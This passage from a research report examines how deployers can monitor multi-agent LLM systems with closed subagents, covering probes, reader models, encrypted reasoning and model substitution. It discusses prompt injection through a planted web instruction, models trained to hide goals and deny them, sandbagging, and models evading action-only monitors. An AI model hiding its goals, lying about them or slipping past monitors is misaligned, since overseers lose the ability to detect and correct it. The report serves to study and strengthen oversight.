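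Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge that gradients measure local sensitivity and do not reveal the full causes of a choice. A simple calculation shows how misleading this can be. If the orchestrator turns scores z into probabilities with the usual exponential formula, then

∂ log pᵢ / ∂zᵢ = 1 − pᵢ.

At a probability of 0.5 the slope is 0.5, but at 0.99 it is 0.01. An expert that the orchestrator selects almost every time can therefore have a tiny gradient even if the system would fail without it. This may explain part of the gap between how often an expert is selected and its intrinsic importance.

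Duplicates in the main pool may also explain some of it. Three of the Llama copies in the paper's list of experts have the same near-zero temperature, so they should write almost identical answers. Which of them gets the most work is then largely arbitrary, and the system could easily do without any one of them.

The mixed pool is closer to the systems this report covers. With this pool, the orchestrator took longer to settle on a routing pattern, and intrinsic importance was spread across more experts, but most of the routing still went to a few. The mismatch between routing and intrinsic importance therefore also appeared among models that really differ.

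INFORM needs access to the orchestrator's gradients but not to the experts' internals, so the experts can be closed models. In principle, Sakana AI could apply it to Fugu's selection head. Ghosh and colleagues have not tested it on orchestrators trained entirely by reinforcement learning.

### Detecting a tool call in advance

Some orchestrators delegate by writing a tool call, so a probe that detects upcoming tool calls could also detect delegation before it happens. However, the experiments below used ordinary tools rather than other models.

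In *Beyond the Black Box*, Tatsat and Shater (2026) tested probes on two open-weight models, GPT-OSS 20B and Gemma 3 27B. They averaged each model's activations over the last 32 tokens before a step and passed them through a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites activations as a much longer list of features, most of them zero, so that each feature ideally corresponds to one recognisable pattern. One probe used these features to predict whether the step needed a tool, and was right 75.3% of the time on GPT-OSS and 71.4% on Gemma (guessing would give about 50%). Another classified the next tool action as low, medium or high risk, with 90.3% accuracy on GPT-OSS and 88.5% on Gemma.

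The risk figures are less impressive than they look because about 89% of the GPT-OSS test actions were low risk, and always predicting "low" would have been nearly as accurate. The probe's results on high-risk actions are better evidence. It flagged 49 of 69, with 20 false alarms. Several of its most useful features related to passwords and logins, which an investigator could examine first. Probes on the raw activations were more accurate, at 81.8% and 81.0% for tool need and 94.0% and 96.3% for risk, but they did not provide such a list of features.

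It is also unclear whether the first probe detects the model's decision. Tatsat and Shater trained it on whether the correct next step used a tool, not on what the model did. When they ran GPT-OSS on test tasks, it failed to call a tool in 34.2% of the steps that needed one, and the probe flagged about 75% of these failures. These flags could be useful warnings, but in the main test the probe also flagged 74% of all the steps that needed a tool, so its score seems to depend more on the task than on what the model is about to do. Their ablation tests don't show whether the probe detects the decision, because they removed features from the probe's input and left the model's computation unchanged.

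Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, found a similar gap between the information in a model's activations and its behaviour. Probes on activations recorded before a model wrote anything predicted whether it would fail without a tool, with AUROCs of 0.89 to 0.96 across six models. Yet the same models often called tools for questions they could answer without them. Using the probe's prediction to write the first sentence of the model's response reduced tool calls by 38% and accuracy by 1.7%.

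The UK's AI Security Institute found that probes for sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, can get worse as models grow and tasks become harder. Tool-call probes don't show the same general decline. Tatsat and Shater do not report one, and Sun and colleagues' results were weakest on tasks of medium difficulty, where a model sometimes succeeds without a tool. In *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model*, Yeats, Kennedy and colleagues (2026) used probes to detect incorrect tool calls, and the AUROC was about 0.06 higher for models with 70 billion weights than for those with around 8 billion. Their requests were short and clean, though, and a long coding job could be harder.

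Changing the activations gives stronger evidence about how the model decides to call a tool. *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?* (2026) identifies a direction in Qwen3-8B's activations that controls this decision. Changing only the verb in a request, from one that asks for execution to one that asks for analysis, can also make the model write a reply instead of calling a tool. Su and colleagues built their orchestrator from the same model, so it would be a natural place to look for a similar mechanism.

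In *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to change which tool a model calls. They averaged the model's activations over two or three example requests for each tool, then added the difference between two tools' averages to its activations while it processed a new request. In eight models, this switched the call to the intended tool for 56–78% of tool pairs, but it failed on near-synonyms such as "send_email" and "send_message". Two coding subagents from different companies might be just as hard to separate if the orchestrator has similar descriptions of them.

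Predicting the tool without intervening on the model may not require activations. Wu and colleagues could identify the required tool about as well with a separate text encoder, given only the request, as with the model's own activations. White-box access is more likely to help when the orchestrator's written reasoning is misleading. *Therefore I am. I Think* (2026) investigates one way this could happen, where a model settles on a tool call before it writes the reasoning that appears to justify it.

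### The subagent's answer

If the firm could use all of these methods on its orchestrator, it might learn that the word "payment" in the bug report led the orchestrator to choose company A's coder, and that a slightly different report would have gone elsewhere. A probe might flag the call as risky before the orchestrator sent it. None of this would explain why the patch lets anyone cancel a payment, because the coder wrote the patch after the orchestrator sent the call. *Interpreting Agentic Systems* (2026) argues more generally that explanations of individual components, even taken together, do not explain how a whole system fails.

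INFORM's orchestrator processes the start of each subagent's answer before choosing. But the "representation" whose gradient Ghosh and colleagues measure is BERT's encoding of 30 tokens of text, and contains none of the subagent's own activations. If two coders began their answers with the same 30 tokens, their representations would be identical, even if one went on to write a correct patch and the other a flawed one.

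## What the orchestrator's activations keep of a subagent's reasoning

Unlike INFORM's orchestrator, the one in the bug-fixing system reads the coder's whole reply. The firm may therefore find in the orchestrator's activations some trace of how the coder arrived at the patch, but only if reaching the same patch another way would have led the coder to write a different reply.

### The data-processing inequality

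A standard result in information theory, the data-processing inequality, makes this precise. It needs four symbols:

- S is the coder's internal state as it works, meaning its activations and any written reasoning that company A withholds.
- M is the message that the coder sends back.
- A is the orchestrator's activations once it has read M.
- C is the context that both models already have, such as the bug report and the orchestrator's instruction.

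These vary from run to run, partly because models pick tokens at random and partly because the coder may open files or web pages that the orchestrator never reads. The mutual information I(S;M|C) is the average number of bits by which M reduces the uncertainty about S for someone who already knows C. If M is the only route from the coder to the orchestrator, then

I(S;A|C) ≤ I(S;M|C).

In words, the orchestrator's activations contain no more information about the coder's internal state than the message does. To see why, split the information that M and A jointly carry about S in two ways:

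I(S;M,A|C) = I(S;M|C) + I(S;A|M,C) = I(S;A|C) + I(S;M|A,C).

Given M and C, the orchestrator's activations depend only on its weights and its own random choices, which are independent of S, so I(S;A|M,C) = 0. The last term, I(S;M|A,C), cannot be negative, so dropping it gives the inequality.

Suppose the billing fix needs a library for retrying failed payments. In one run, the coder compares several libraries and picks the best. In another, it follows an instruction to use that same library, which an attacker planted in a web page it opened. Both times it sends back the same patch with the same explanation, that the library is reliable and well maintained. The orchestrator then processes identical tokens in an identical context, so no probe on its activations can distinguish the two runs better than chance, an AUROC of 0.5. The coder's activations may well have differed a great deal between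 the runs, but the firm cannot read them.

Real messages would rarely match so exactly, but a small difference doesn't help much. Say the explanation mentions maintenance in 60% of the runs with a planted instruction and 50% of the others, and the runs are alike in every other way. Then the best possible detector has an AUROC of 0.55, and the message carries about 0.007 bits about the coder's reason. (AcMAS, a detector for systems of several agents, relies on the claim that a compromised agent's messages shift the activations of the agents that receive them, which requires the messages to differ.)

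M has to include everything that passes from the coder to the orchestrator, including stray files in a shared folder, the results of any shared tools, and perhaps the time that a reply takes. The firm can make M differ between the two runs by recording the web pages that the coder opens and adding them to the orchestrator's context.

The inequality limits how much information the orchestrator's activations can hold, not how easy that information is to use. A linear probe on the orchestrator could easily outperform a crude text classifier, because the orchestrator has already interpreted the patch. But a good enough reader of the same text could detect anything the probe can. The inequality also gives only an upper limit, so ordinary messages might still preserve nearly everything that matters, and how much they lose in practice has to be measured.

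### Replaying the same conversation

A monitor has native access if it uses the activations of the computation that produced a behaviour, rather than those of a model rereading the text. Oldfield, Im and colleagues (2026) compared the two in *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit From Original Model Computations?* and found that native access helped monitors surprisingly little.

In their main task, a model reads an anecdote from an online forum and decides whether the author is in the wrong, answering A or B. It does this once with a neutral prompt and once with a hint, such as the user remarking that the author seems to be in the wrong. Let q* be the hinted answer, q the model's answer with the hint and q₀ its answer without. Oldfield and colleagues kept only the cases where q = q*, and set the label y to

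y = 1 if q₀ ≠ q*, and 0 if q₀ = q*.

The monitor sees only the run with the hint and has to work out whether the hint changed the model's answer. This is quite close to the library example, since the model gives the same single letter whether it followed the hint or would have chosen that letter anyway. The important difference is that the monitor can see the hint.

In a second task, a model fetches a pull request (a proposed code change) and accepts or rejects it. The fetched data include an injected note that a human reviewer has approved the code. The monitor has to determine whether the model would have rejected the change without the note.

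Each monitor is the model itself plus a very small set of extra weights that switch on only after the conversation has ended. It then uses the stored computations from the conversation to answer a question such as "Would the answer have changed without the hint?" Oldfield and colleagues trained one monitor on the original computations and three others on altered replays. For the first replay, another model paraphrased the anecdote. The second kept the words but packed the whole conversation into a single user message. The third kept the words and the layout but added an opening note that this was a replay. All four monitors had to predict the labels from the original run.

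The table gives the AUROCs. The answer margin is the gap between the model's log-probabilities for the two possible answers in the original run, which measures how strongly the model favored its answer. In the last row, the model answers the monitoring question without any training.

| Monitor | Qwen3-14B, anecdotes | Qwen3-32B, anecdotes | Gemma-4-12B, anecdotes | Gemma-4-31B, anecdotes | Qwen3-14B, pull requests | Gemma-4-12B, pull requests |
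|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original computation | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.80 |
| Replay with added note | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.79 |
| Replay in one message | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.74 |
| Paraphrased replay | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.77 |
| Answer margin | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.56 | 0.82 |
| Untrained self-report | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.80 | 0.46 | 0.57 |

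The native monitor beat the best of the altered replays in every column, but never by more than 0.014, or about one more correctly ranked pair in 70. For Gemma-4-12B on the anecdotes, the gap was 0.004, and the confidence interval includes zero. Paraphrasing lowered the score much more, by 0.07 to 0.10 on the anecdotes, so the exact wording seems to matter more than access to the original run. That is a problem for orchestrators like the one in AOrchestra, which typically receives a short summary of a subagent's work.

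In some cases, paraphrasing the input changed the label (172 of 985 test cases for Qwen3-14B), because the model's unhinted answer depended on the anecdote's wording. Every monitor did worse on these cases, but the native monitor's lead was often considerably larger than on the full test set. The answer margin did especially badly, with an AUROC up to 0.275 lower than on the other cases. A firm probably cares most about borderline decisions like these, so the native monitor's average lead may understate how useful native access is to it.

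Native access also helped Qwen3-14B's monitor predict a hint's effect before the model saw the hint, so the benefit does not come only from detecting that effect as it happens.

However, all of these monitors used the weights of the model they monitored, and Oldfield and colleagues did not test a different model as the reader. They also turned off written reasoning and allowed only two answers, each a single token, whereas a patch may follow an hour of work and run to hundreds of lines. The pull request task covered only the two smaller models because the larger ones nearly always accepted or nearly always rejected.

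Even the "original" computations in the table come from a replay. Oldfield and colleagues fed the recorded tokens back through the model unchanged, and found on Qwen3-14B that monitors trained on the replay did almost exactly as well as monitors trained on the live run. If the firm saves every token its tester reads and writes, it can therefore recover the tester's activations later. It can't do this for the coder, even with a perfect transcript, because it doesn't have the coder's weights.

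### When a different model does the reading

A reader model is an inspectable model that reads another model's text so that the reader's activations can be monitored. An orchestrator that reads subagents' replies is already a kind of reader model, and the firm could add another one just for monitoring.

The best results for reader models come from *Sightline* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026), which presents a tool that determines which parts of a prompt a model used. A program often fills a template with several pieces of data, such as a user's question and a retrieved document, and 12–14% of these pieces have no effect on the output. A transformer moves information between positions only through attention, which weighs earlier tokens when the model processes a later one. The tool therefore runs the prompt and output through a model once and records how strongly the output attends to each piece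 of data in every part of the model. A trained classifier then uses these records to separate the pieces the model used from those it only read.

Xu and colleagues treated each of four open-weight models in turn as closed and had the other three read its calls. They scored the results by Macro-F1, an average of accuracy-like scores for the used and unused pieces, with a maximum of 100. Qwen3-8B scored 84.9, 85.3 and 83.2 on the calls of the other three models, which scored 84.1, 86.7 and 81.1 on their own. Across all twelve pairs, the reader scored between 4.2 points lower and 3.2 points higher than the model that made the calls. Looking only for text shared by the input and the output scored about 15 points lower than reading through Qwen3-8B.

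So a firm that had the planted instruction could probably use an open-weight model to check whether the instruction affected the coder's patch. But in this study, other language models read the prompt and the output, and labeled a piece of data as used only if the output visibly reflected it. If a planted instruction recommended the library that the coder would have chosen anyway, this method might flag the instruction without showing whether it changed the choice.

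Whether such a cause leaves evidence in the text depends partly on the task. Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2026), in *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?*, trained small models to exploit a hint containing the correct answer, and compared probes on the answer's activations with monitors that read text. In mathematics, the text monitors could match the probes, because a model that copied the hint often wrote working that did not lead to its answer. Commonsense questions were harder for the text monitors, because many lines of reasoning can support the same answer. Choosing a library seems more like the commonsense questions, since the coder can write a plausible case for almost any respectable library, whatever its real reason was.

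A reader can also fail because its knowledge differs from that of the model it is reading. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly. Some probes used that model's activations on the question, and others used a different model's activations on the same question. The target models were Qwen-2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B. On the full test sets, probes using another model's activations did about as well as those using the target's own in mathematics, and did so for two of the three target models on factual questions.

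But the models were right or wrong together on 75–80% of questions, so a probe on Llama can appear to predict Qwen's mistakes by predicting Llama's own. When Ashuach and colleagues looked only at questions where one model was right and the other wrong, probes on a model's own activations predicted its correctness better than probes on another model's in all nine combinations of model and factual dataset. The advantage was modest. In a later version of the test, which added the larger Qwen-3-32B as a possible reader, it was between 0.015 and 0.034 AUROC for the same three models. It was near zero in the early layers and grew in the deeper ones, which fits the idea that each model retrieves its own memories. In mathematics there was no such advantage, and probes on another model often did better.

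Writing a patch involves both kinds of work. An algorithm's correctness depends on the problem, which any competent model can examine, but whether the coder correctly remembers an obscure function in a payment library depends on its training. Ashuach and colleagues did not test programming, so it's unclear which kind matters more for patches.

A reader's own knowledge can do more harm than leaving gaps. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, studied verbalizers, which are language models that translate another model's activations into plain language. On six simple factual tasks used in earlier work, the better of two verbalization methods averaged 64% with Llama 3.1. The same model also scored 64% when given only the text. With Ministral, the text-only score was higher, at 68% against 61% with activations.

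Li and colleagues then trained a target model on biographies of invented people. A verbalizer that had not learned these biographies got every question wrong, even though it had the target's activations. In the reverse test, the verbalizer knew the invented people and the target did not. The right score would have been zero, but the better method from the earlier tasks gave correct answers 12–45% of the time, depending on the question. Some of these could be lucky guesses, since each question had at most ten possible answers, but the verbalizer seems to have often reported its own knowledge as the target's.

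The same could happen with the firm's orchestrator. When it reads that the coder chose a library, it may represent that library as trustworthy because of what it learned in its own training. A probe would then detect the orchestrator's assessment of the library, which the firm could easily mistake for the coder's.

None of this means that different models represent the world in completely different ways. Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, found a way around the problem that a probe's weights fit only one model. They run every model on the same few hundred example texts, called anchors. If u is a model's list of activations on a new text and v is its list on an anchor, the distance between them is the angle

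s(u, v) = arccos(u · v / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)).

The angles to all the anchors form a list of the same length for models of any size, so a probe trained on one model's list can run on another's. On average, transferred probes kept at least 85% of the original AUROC above chance, but on one set of trick questions, AUROC fell from 0.89 to about 0.73.

The firm could use this method to move a probe from its orchestrator to its tester. If Company A agreed, it could also run the firm's probe on the coder. But the method needs activations from the model being monitored, so it can't derive a coder's activations from an orchestrator's.

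It is also unclear whether access to activations would help the firm if it already had a good text reader. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, tested this on odd behaviours that models show without special training. In one case, Gemma-3-27B misread a short function for generating random numbers and gave the wrong range of outputs in 26 of 30 tries. When the researchers renamed the parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the model made the error only once in 30 tries.

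Karvonen and colleagues gave a strong model, Claude Opus 4.8, the transcript and a proposed edit to the prompt, and asked whether the edit would change the behaviour. Adding any of three tools for reading the original model's activations did not improve its predictions. The tools usually detected both the relevant feature of the prompt and the behaviour, but almost never connected them. One tool's descriptions explicitly stated the causal link for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour.

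For ordinary bugs, then, the firm may lose little by having only text. But Karvonen and colleagues did not let the predictor intervene on the activations, and the models they studied were not trying to conceal anything. They note that the same kinds of tools have clearly helped in experiments where researchers trained a model to hide something.

### The same denial, once honest and once a lie

Native access has its clearest advantage in detecting concealment. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies et al., 2026) describes probes trained to detect knowing falsehoods, which are statements a model makes while believing them to be false. The training set contains 163,016 transcripts. A careful reader could catch nearly all the falsehoods in it, because they contradict something earlier in the transcript or a well-known fact. Hollinsworth and colleagues then tested whether the probes could also catch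 falsehoods that nobody could identify from the transcript.

One of these tests used versions of Qwen3.6-27B that were further trained to pursue a hidden goal and deny having it. In the cleanest comparison, two versions with different goals both deny having the same goal, so the denial is true for one and a lie for the other. With the written reasoning removed, the transcripts have the same structure, but a probe on the models' activations told them apart with an AUROC of 0.995. It caught 94% of the lies and wrongly flagged 3% of the honest denials. A reader model would receive essentially the same text in both cases, so it could only guess.

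The results were less consistent across all eight versions. The AUROC was between 0.90 and 0.997 on five of them, 0.81 and 0.83 on two, and only 0.63 on the last, a model trained to underperform in mathematics. Hollinsworth and colleagues suspect that this model didn't believe it had the goal. When they put an example of its hidden behaviour in the context, the AUROC rose to 0.93.

Another version steered enterprise customers toward a fictional cloud company but behaved normally with free users. The probe caught 94% of its false denials to enterprise customers but only 2% of its denials to free users. Perhaps the model "believes" it has the goal only when the system prompt mentions an enterprise customer. Even with native access, a probe may therefore miss a hidden goal in a run where the goal is dormant.

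Detecting lies didn't always require activations. When the model was asked whether it had answered truthfully, the relative probability it assigned to admitting or denying a lie gave a median AUROC of 0.913 across the eight versions, compared with 0.908 for the probe. A deployer could use this method with a closed model if the provider returned those probabilities.

Two other tests in the paper are weaker evidence for native access, although the probes did very well on both. In one, models developed in China answered politically sensitive questions, and every probe had an AUROC of at least 0.98 on all but the smallest model. But Claude Haiku 4.5 labeled the answers by reading them, so a text reader without the same censorship can evidently catch these falsehoods. Hollinsworth and colleagues assume that no such reader is available. In the other test, a hint led a model to change its answer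 to a multiple-choice question. The researchers established what the model really believed by asking the question ten times without the hint, which a deployer can also do through a text interface.

Text monitors came closer to matching probes on tasks where a model has to act. Hollinsworth and colleagues gave agents an ordinary job and a secret side task in two sets of simulated environments. Their probes reached AUROCs of 0.987 and 0.980, against 0.977 and 0.976 for the best monitors that read the agents' actions but not their written reasoning. An agent has to act to pursue a side task, and its actions appear in the text. The gap was wider under a strict limit on false alarms, and such a limit matters more when sabotage is rare. At a threshold that flagged 1% of harmless steps, the best probe on Qwen3.5-397B caught 25 to 28 percentage points more of the steps after sabotage began than a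 text monitor using Kimi K3.

The value of native access also depends on the quality of the probe. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) tested a standard deception probe on lies that a model told under pressure. Its AUROC was 0.374, worse than guessing, while a probe designed for that kind of lie reached 0.697. They also discuss a 2025 benchmark in which Parrack and colleagues compared text monitors alone with text monitors combined with probes, and found that the probes often picked up spurious patterns. Such probes may, for example, flag fiction and role-play as deception. Hollinsworth and colleagues cite the same benchmark as evidence that probes can match or beat text monitors. Both readings could be right, since a probe can be useful on average and still fail badly on a particular kind of text.

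*Telling FIBS* is consistent with Oldfield and colleagues' finding that native access adds almost nothing. A model's internal state depends on its weights and on the text it has processed, and Oldfield and colleagues' replays kept the weights and nearly all the text. The two denials in *Telling FIBS* came from models with different weights, and only that difference made one a lie and the other true. The firm lacks the coder's weights, and often part of its input as well, so the small benefit that Oldfield and colleagues measured is not a good estimate of what the firm is missing.

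### When a reader model is a fair substitute

If the text alone determines the answer to the firm's question, a good reader model should be nearly as useful as access to the coder. For example, the hole that lets anyone cancel a payment is in the code regardless of the coder's reasoning. A reader can also trace the patch to a web page that the coder opened, if the firm has saved the page and the patch visibly draws on it.

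The reader will probably predict the coder's mistakes well when they come from the difficulty of the problem, and less well when they come from gaps in the coder's memory. The firm could check this by having the reader predict the coder's results on old bugs with known fixes. It should look separately at the bugs where the reader and the coder would get different results, because otherwise the reader can score well just by predicting its own mistakes.

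A reader model is a poor substitute when the question is about the coder's knowledge or goals. That includes the firm's original question of whether the coder wrote the hole by mistake or on purpose, since either could produce the same careless-looking patch. A reader from the coder's own family might still help, because related models probably share more knowledge. But the two denials in *Telling FIBS* came from versions of the same model, so even a closely related reader can lack what the firm is looking for.

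## What a deployer can see of a closed subagent

A reader model can use only the text it receives, and the provider of a closed subagent decides what that text is. When company A's coder replies to the firm's orchestrator, it sends the patch, an explanation of the patch and other content, but the firm cannot read all of the reply.

### What comes back with a reply

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google offer models that reason in text before they answer, but the companies generally withhold the raw reasoning and return a summary, an encrypted copy, or both.

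A model working on a long job needs its earlier reasoning at the next step, but the provider may not want to store that reasoning in readable form. So the customer's software keeps the ciphertext, which the customer can't read, and sends it back with the next request. The provider's server then decrypts it for the model. The essay *Codex Is Still Open Source* (2026) describes a second use of the same method at OpenAI. When a long session approaches the limit of what the model can process, the server compresses the earlier turns into an encrypted block, and the customer cannot tell which parts of them the server kept or dropped.

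Anthropic's interface has a similar feature, a signature in Claude's "thinking" block. Cryptography Engineering's *Let's talk about encrypted reasoning* describes an error message about this signature that a cryptographer encountered while connecting a software agent to Claude. The signature presumably lets the server detect changes to the block. Google's Gemini models return encrypted "thought signatures", which also carry reasoning from one turn to the next.

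| Part of the reply | Can the deployer read it? | What it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Final text and tool calls | Yes | The patch, the explanation and any commands the coder wants to run |
| Reasoning summary | If the provider supplies one | A shortened account of the reasoning |
| Encrypted reasoning | No | That the model reasoned, and very roughly how much |
| Usage counts | Yes | How many tokens the model read and wrote, often with a separate figure for reasoning |
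| Model name | Yes | Which model the provider says it used |

The reply does not include weights, activations or gradients. It may not include token probabilities either, which *Telling FIBS* found to be as good as a probe at detecting hidden goals. OpenAI's reply format has a field for them, but the field is empty in the documentation's example of a job with several agents.

Usage counts could help a deployer distinguish two runs whose text is identical, because comparing several payment libraries would probably take the coder more reasoning tokens than following a planted instruction. But the counts would be noisy, and a coder could hide the difference by padding its reasoning.

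The encrypted reasoning is part of the message M in the data-processing inequality. In principle it contains everything in the raw reasoning, so it raises the theoretical limit on what the orchestrator could learn. But if the encryption is sound, nobody without the key can extract that information, and the firm can learn only the length of the block.

A deployer can read a reasoning summary, but it may omit the most important sentence, and the provider can stop supplying it. According to OpenAI's documentation, reasoning summaries are unavailable when a model runs a team of subagents. Hyrax (2026), a software vendor's blog, quotes a developer who complained that without the reasoning, other models could no longer analyse a session that had gone wrong.

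### Codex encrypts its agents' instructions

Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, consists of an open-source program on the developer's computer and closed models on OpenAI's servers. Its May 2026 documentation, *Subagents*, explains how to give each subagent a different model. In one example, GPT-5.4 reviews code, GPT-5.4-mini checks documentation and a version of GPT-5.3 explores the codebase. Users could open a subagent's thread to inspect its work, and the local log recorded the main agent's instructions in plain text, until OpenAI withdrew some of this information in June 2026.

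On 5 June OpenAI merged a change that encrypts those instructions. A log entry that used to read "Review the authentication changes and report regressions" now contains only ciphertext. According to *Codex Is Still Open Source*, the server encrypts the instruction before it reaches the developer's computer. Codex stores the ciphertext and sends it back when it starts the subagent, and the server then decrypts it. The same applies to later messages and follow-up tasks. OpenAI and the subagent can therefore read the instruction, but the developer cannot.

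The change shipped on 8 June. Five days later Ignat Remizov, chief technology officer of the payment service Zolvat, objected in a bug report, *Regression*, that it had removed the readable record of what the main agent delegated. The developer can still see the subagent's tool calls, commands, code changes and final result. But if the subagent deletes a file that it should have kept, the log no longer shows whether the main agent gave a bad instruction or the subagent misunderstood a good one.

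The EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to keep automatic logs. Vaughan (2026), in *The Encrypted Delegation Problem*, a post on a blog about Codex, warns that a company that cannot show what its agents were doing might not meet this requirement. That could matter to a bank or a hospital, although an ordinary coding assistant doesn't obviously count as high-risk.

The change affected only models that used the encrypted version of the multi-agent protocol, and which models used it shifted over the summer. In early July, users found that GPT-5.5 used the encrypted version even after they had switched it off in their settings. The Decoder's *OpenAI's Codex now encrypts instructions between AI agents* reports that OpenAI apparently moved GPT-5.5 back to the readable version later. The table in Vaughan's *Encrypted Subagent Delegation* still lists GPT-5.5 as encrypted, so its status in mid-July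 is uncertain. The accounts agree that encryption was compulsory for Sol and Terra, the two larger GPT-5.6 models, and that Luna, the smallest, still used plain text. A developer who wanted readable instructions therefore had to use a weaker model or a workaround.

On 14 July OpenAI also removed the task descriptions from the list of running agents. Meanwhile, several developers reported that subagents failed because the server could not decrypt their instructions, sometimes even when both agents used the same model.

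OpenAI has not explained why it encrypts the instructions, so the possible reasons given here are conjecture. Many developers suspect that it wants to prevent distillation, in which a competitor trains a model on the output of a stronger one. This is plausible because instructions from a good orchestrator would be useful training data. The Decoder considers privacy just as likely, since OpenAI already encrypts other intermediate data to avoid storing it in readable form. Others have suggested that OpenAI is protecting the integrity of the messages or unifying its server software.

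The closest thing to an official statement is second-hand: Vaughan (2026) cites an InfoWorld article in which OpenAI described the protocol as one that "remains under development". Vaughan also reports that the bug report was still open on 27 July, with no official reply. OpenAI evidently values such records for its own use. Its account of how it runs Codex internally says that it keeps telemetry "so we can understand and audit what the agent did".

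By November 2026, the documentation for OpenAI's general developer interface described a beta feature in which a main agent creates and coordinates its own subagents, and messages between agents are encrypted in both directions. The feature is available with GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol, GPT-6.1 Sol and all the GPT-5.6 models. A developer can see, for example, that the main agent started a subagent called "reviewer", whether it shared the earlier conversation, and who sent each later message to whom, but can't read the messages. The developer's own software runs any custom tools the agents call, so those calls remain readable. OpenAI's sample code also prints the subagents' text as it arrives, so at least some of what they write is visible.

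Remizov proposed storing a readable copy next to the encrypted one, but the documentation describes no such copy. Vaughan suggests avoiding the built-in subagents. Instead, the developer runs one Codex session, saves its recommendation to a file and gives that file to a second session as its instruction. Another suggestion is to tell the main agent to write down each task before delegating it, but the agent may not comply, and nobody outside OpenAI could check that the note matched the encrypted instruction.

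The firm's bug-fixing system already works more like the first workaround, because the orchestrator runs on the firm's own machines and sends the coder instructions in plain text. The encryption would matter if the coder used subagents of its own. The firm could still see the instruction sent to the coder and the patch it returned, but only the provider could read the messages the agents used to divide up the work. OpenAI's feature sets no fixed limit on how many subagents a main agent can create, or on how many further layers of subagents those can create.

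### Which model answered

A deployer who knows the coder's name may still not know which model wrote the patch. Customers of Sakana AI's Fugu, for example, see a single model, not the worker that answered.

If the firm used Fugu as its coder, there would be two layers of closed models. The firm would see only the text Sakana AI returned. Sakana AI could inspect its own orchestrator, but it would see only what OpenAI's or Anthropic's interface returned for the workers. The activations behind the hole in the patch would be inside a model run by OpenAI or Anthropic, and the firm would not know which company to ask. It also could not tell whether its coder and its reviewer were the same model, which matters if the reviewer is meant to be an independent check.

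Sometimes a deployer can detect a switched model from the text alone. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, treated this as a statistical problem. The tester sends the same prompts to the interface and to a trusted copy of the model, collects several replies from each and asks whether both sets could have come from the same distribution. Their measure is the maximum mean discrepancy. If x and x′ are two replies from the trusted copy, y and y′ are two replies from the interface, and k measures how similar two replies are, then

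MMD² = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2E[k(x, y)],

where E is the average over many replies. If the two sources are the same, replies are as similar across the sources as within them, and the result is zero. For a simple case, suppose that every reply is "yes" or "no" and that k is 1 when two replies match and 0 otherwise. If the trusted copy answers "yes" 80% of the time and the interface does so 60% of the time, the three averages are 0.68, 0.52 and 0.56, so MMD² is 0.68 + 0.52 − 1.12 = 0.08. The tester then has to decide whether a gap of that size could be chance.

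The test detected a range of alterations, such as compressing the weights or training the model further, at a median rate of 77.4%, using a simple measure of how closely two strings match and about ten replies per prompt. Gao and colleagues tried it on 31 commercial services that offered Meta's open-weight Llama models in the summer of 2024. Eleven of them served something measurably different from the weights Meta released.

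The firm could use this test if it rented its tester from a hosting company, because it could download the same weights for comparison. It has no trusted copy of company A's coder. It could save the coder's replies to a fixed set of prompts and repeat the prompts every week. This would show that something had changed, but not which model the coder used originally, so it would miss a cheaper model that company A had been using from the start.

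A provider can make a model substitution harder to detect by substituting on only some requests, or by recognising test prompts and answering them with the right model. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) found that methods based only on text are weak in both cases. Token probabilities gave stronger evidence, but providers often don't return them. Fugu is even harder to test, with no intention to deceive, because its mix of workers changes with the task. A set of test prompts would show only which workers it chooses for those prompts.

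### Reasoning that never becomes text

Persuading providers to return the raw reasoning would help today, but probably less with each generation of models. In December 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute reported, in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. They have also become better at controlling what their reasoning shows when asked to.

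The institute also told models to escape from weak simulated sandboxes, which are closed-off test environments. Recent models more often evaded a monitor that could see only their actions. A deployer using a closed subagent sees about as much as that monitor did, plus any summary the provider supplies. The institute thinks other methods cannot yet fully replace visible reasoning, so the deployer loses useful evidence when a provider withholds it. But if the coder can plan a hole in the patch without writing the plan down, the plan won't be in the raw reasoning either, and the remaining evidence is in the activations.

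### What the providers can inspect

Company A, the coder's provider, has those activations and can run probes on them, though the firm cannot. Some providers already probe their own models. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) write in *Building Production-Ready Probes for Gemini* that their work contributed to probes that Google has deployed in Gemini for the public. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a filter that combines probes on Claude's activations with separate classifiers.

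This is a good reason to think that someone is looking inside closed models. Company A is much better placed to answer some questions than the firm could ever be with a reader model. *Telling FIBS* used a probe to separate honest denials from lies. Company A could run that kind of probe on the actual computation that produced the patch, and it has the staff and training data to build a good one.

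The published systems, however, are mostly designed to stop users from getting help with weapons or cyberattacks, so a probe may not fire when an honest firm is the user and the coding subagent misbehaves. Coding jobs are also long, and Kramár and colleagues found that probes trained on short texts often fail on long ones.

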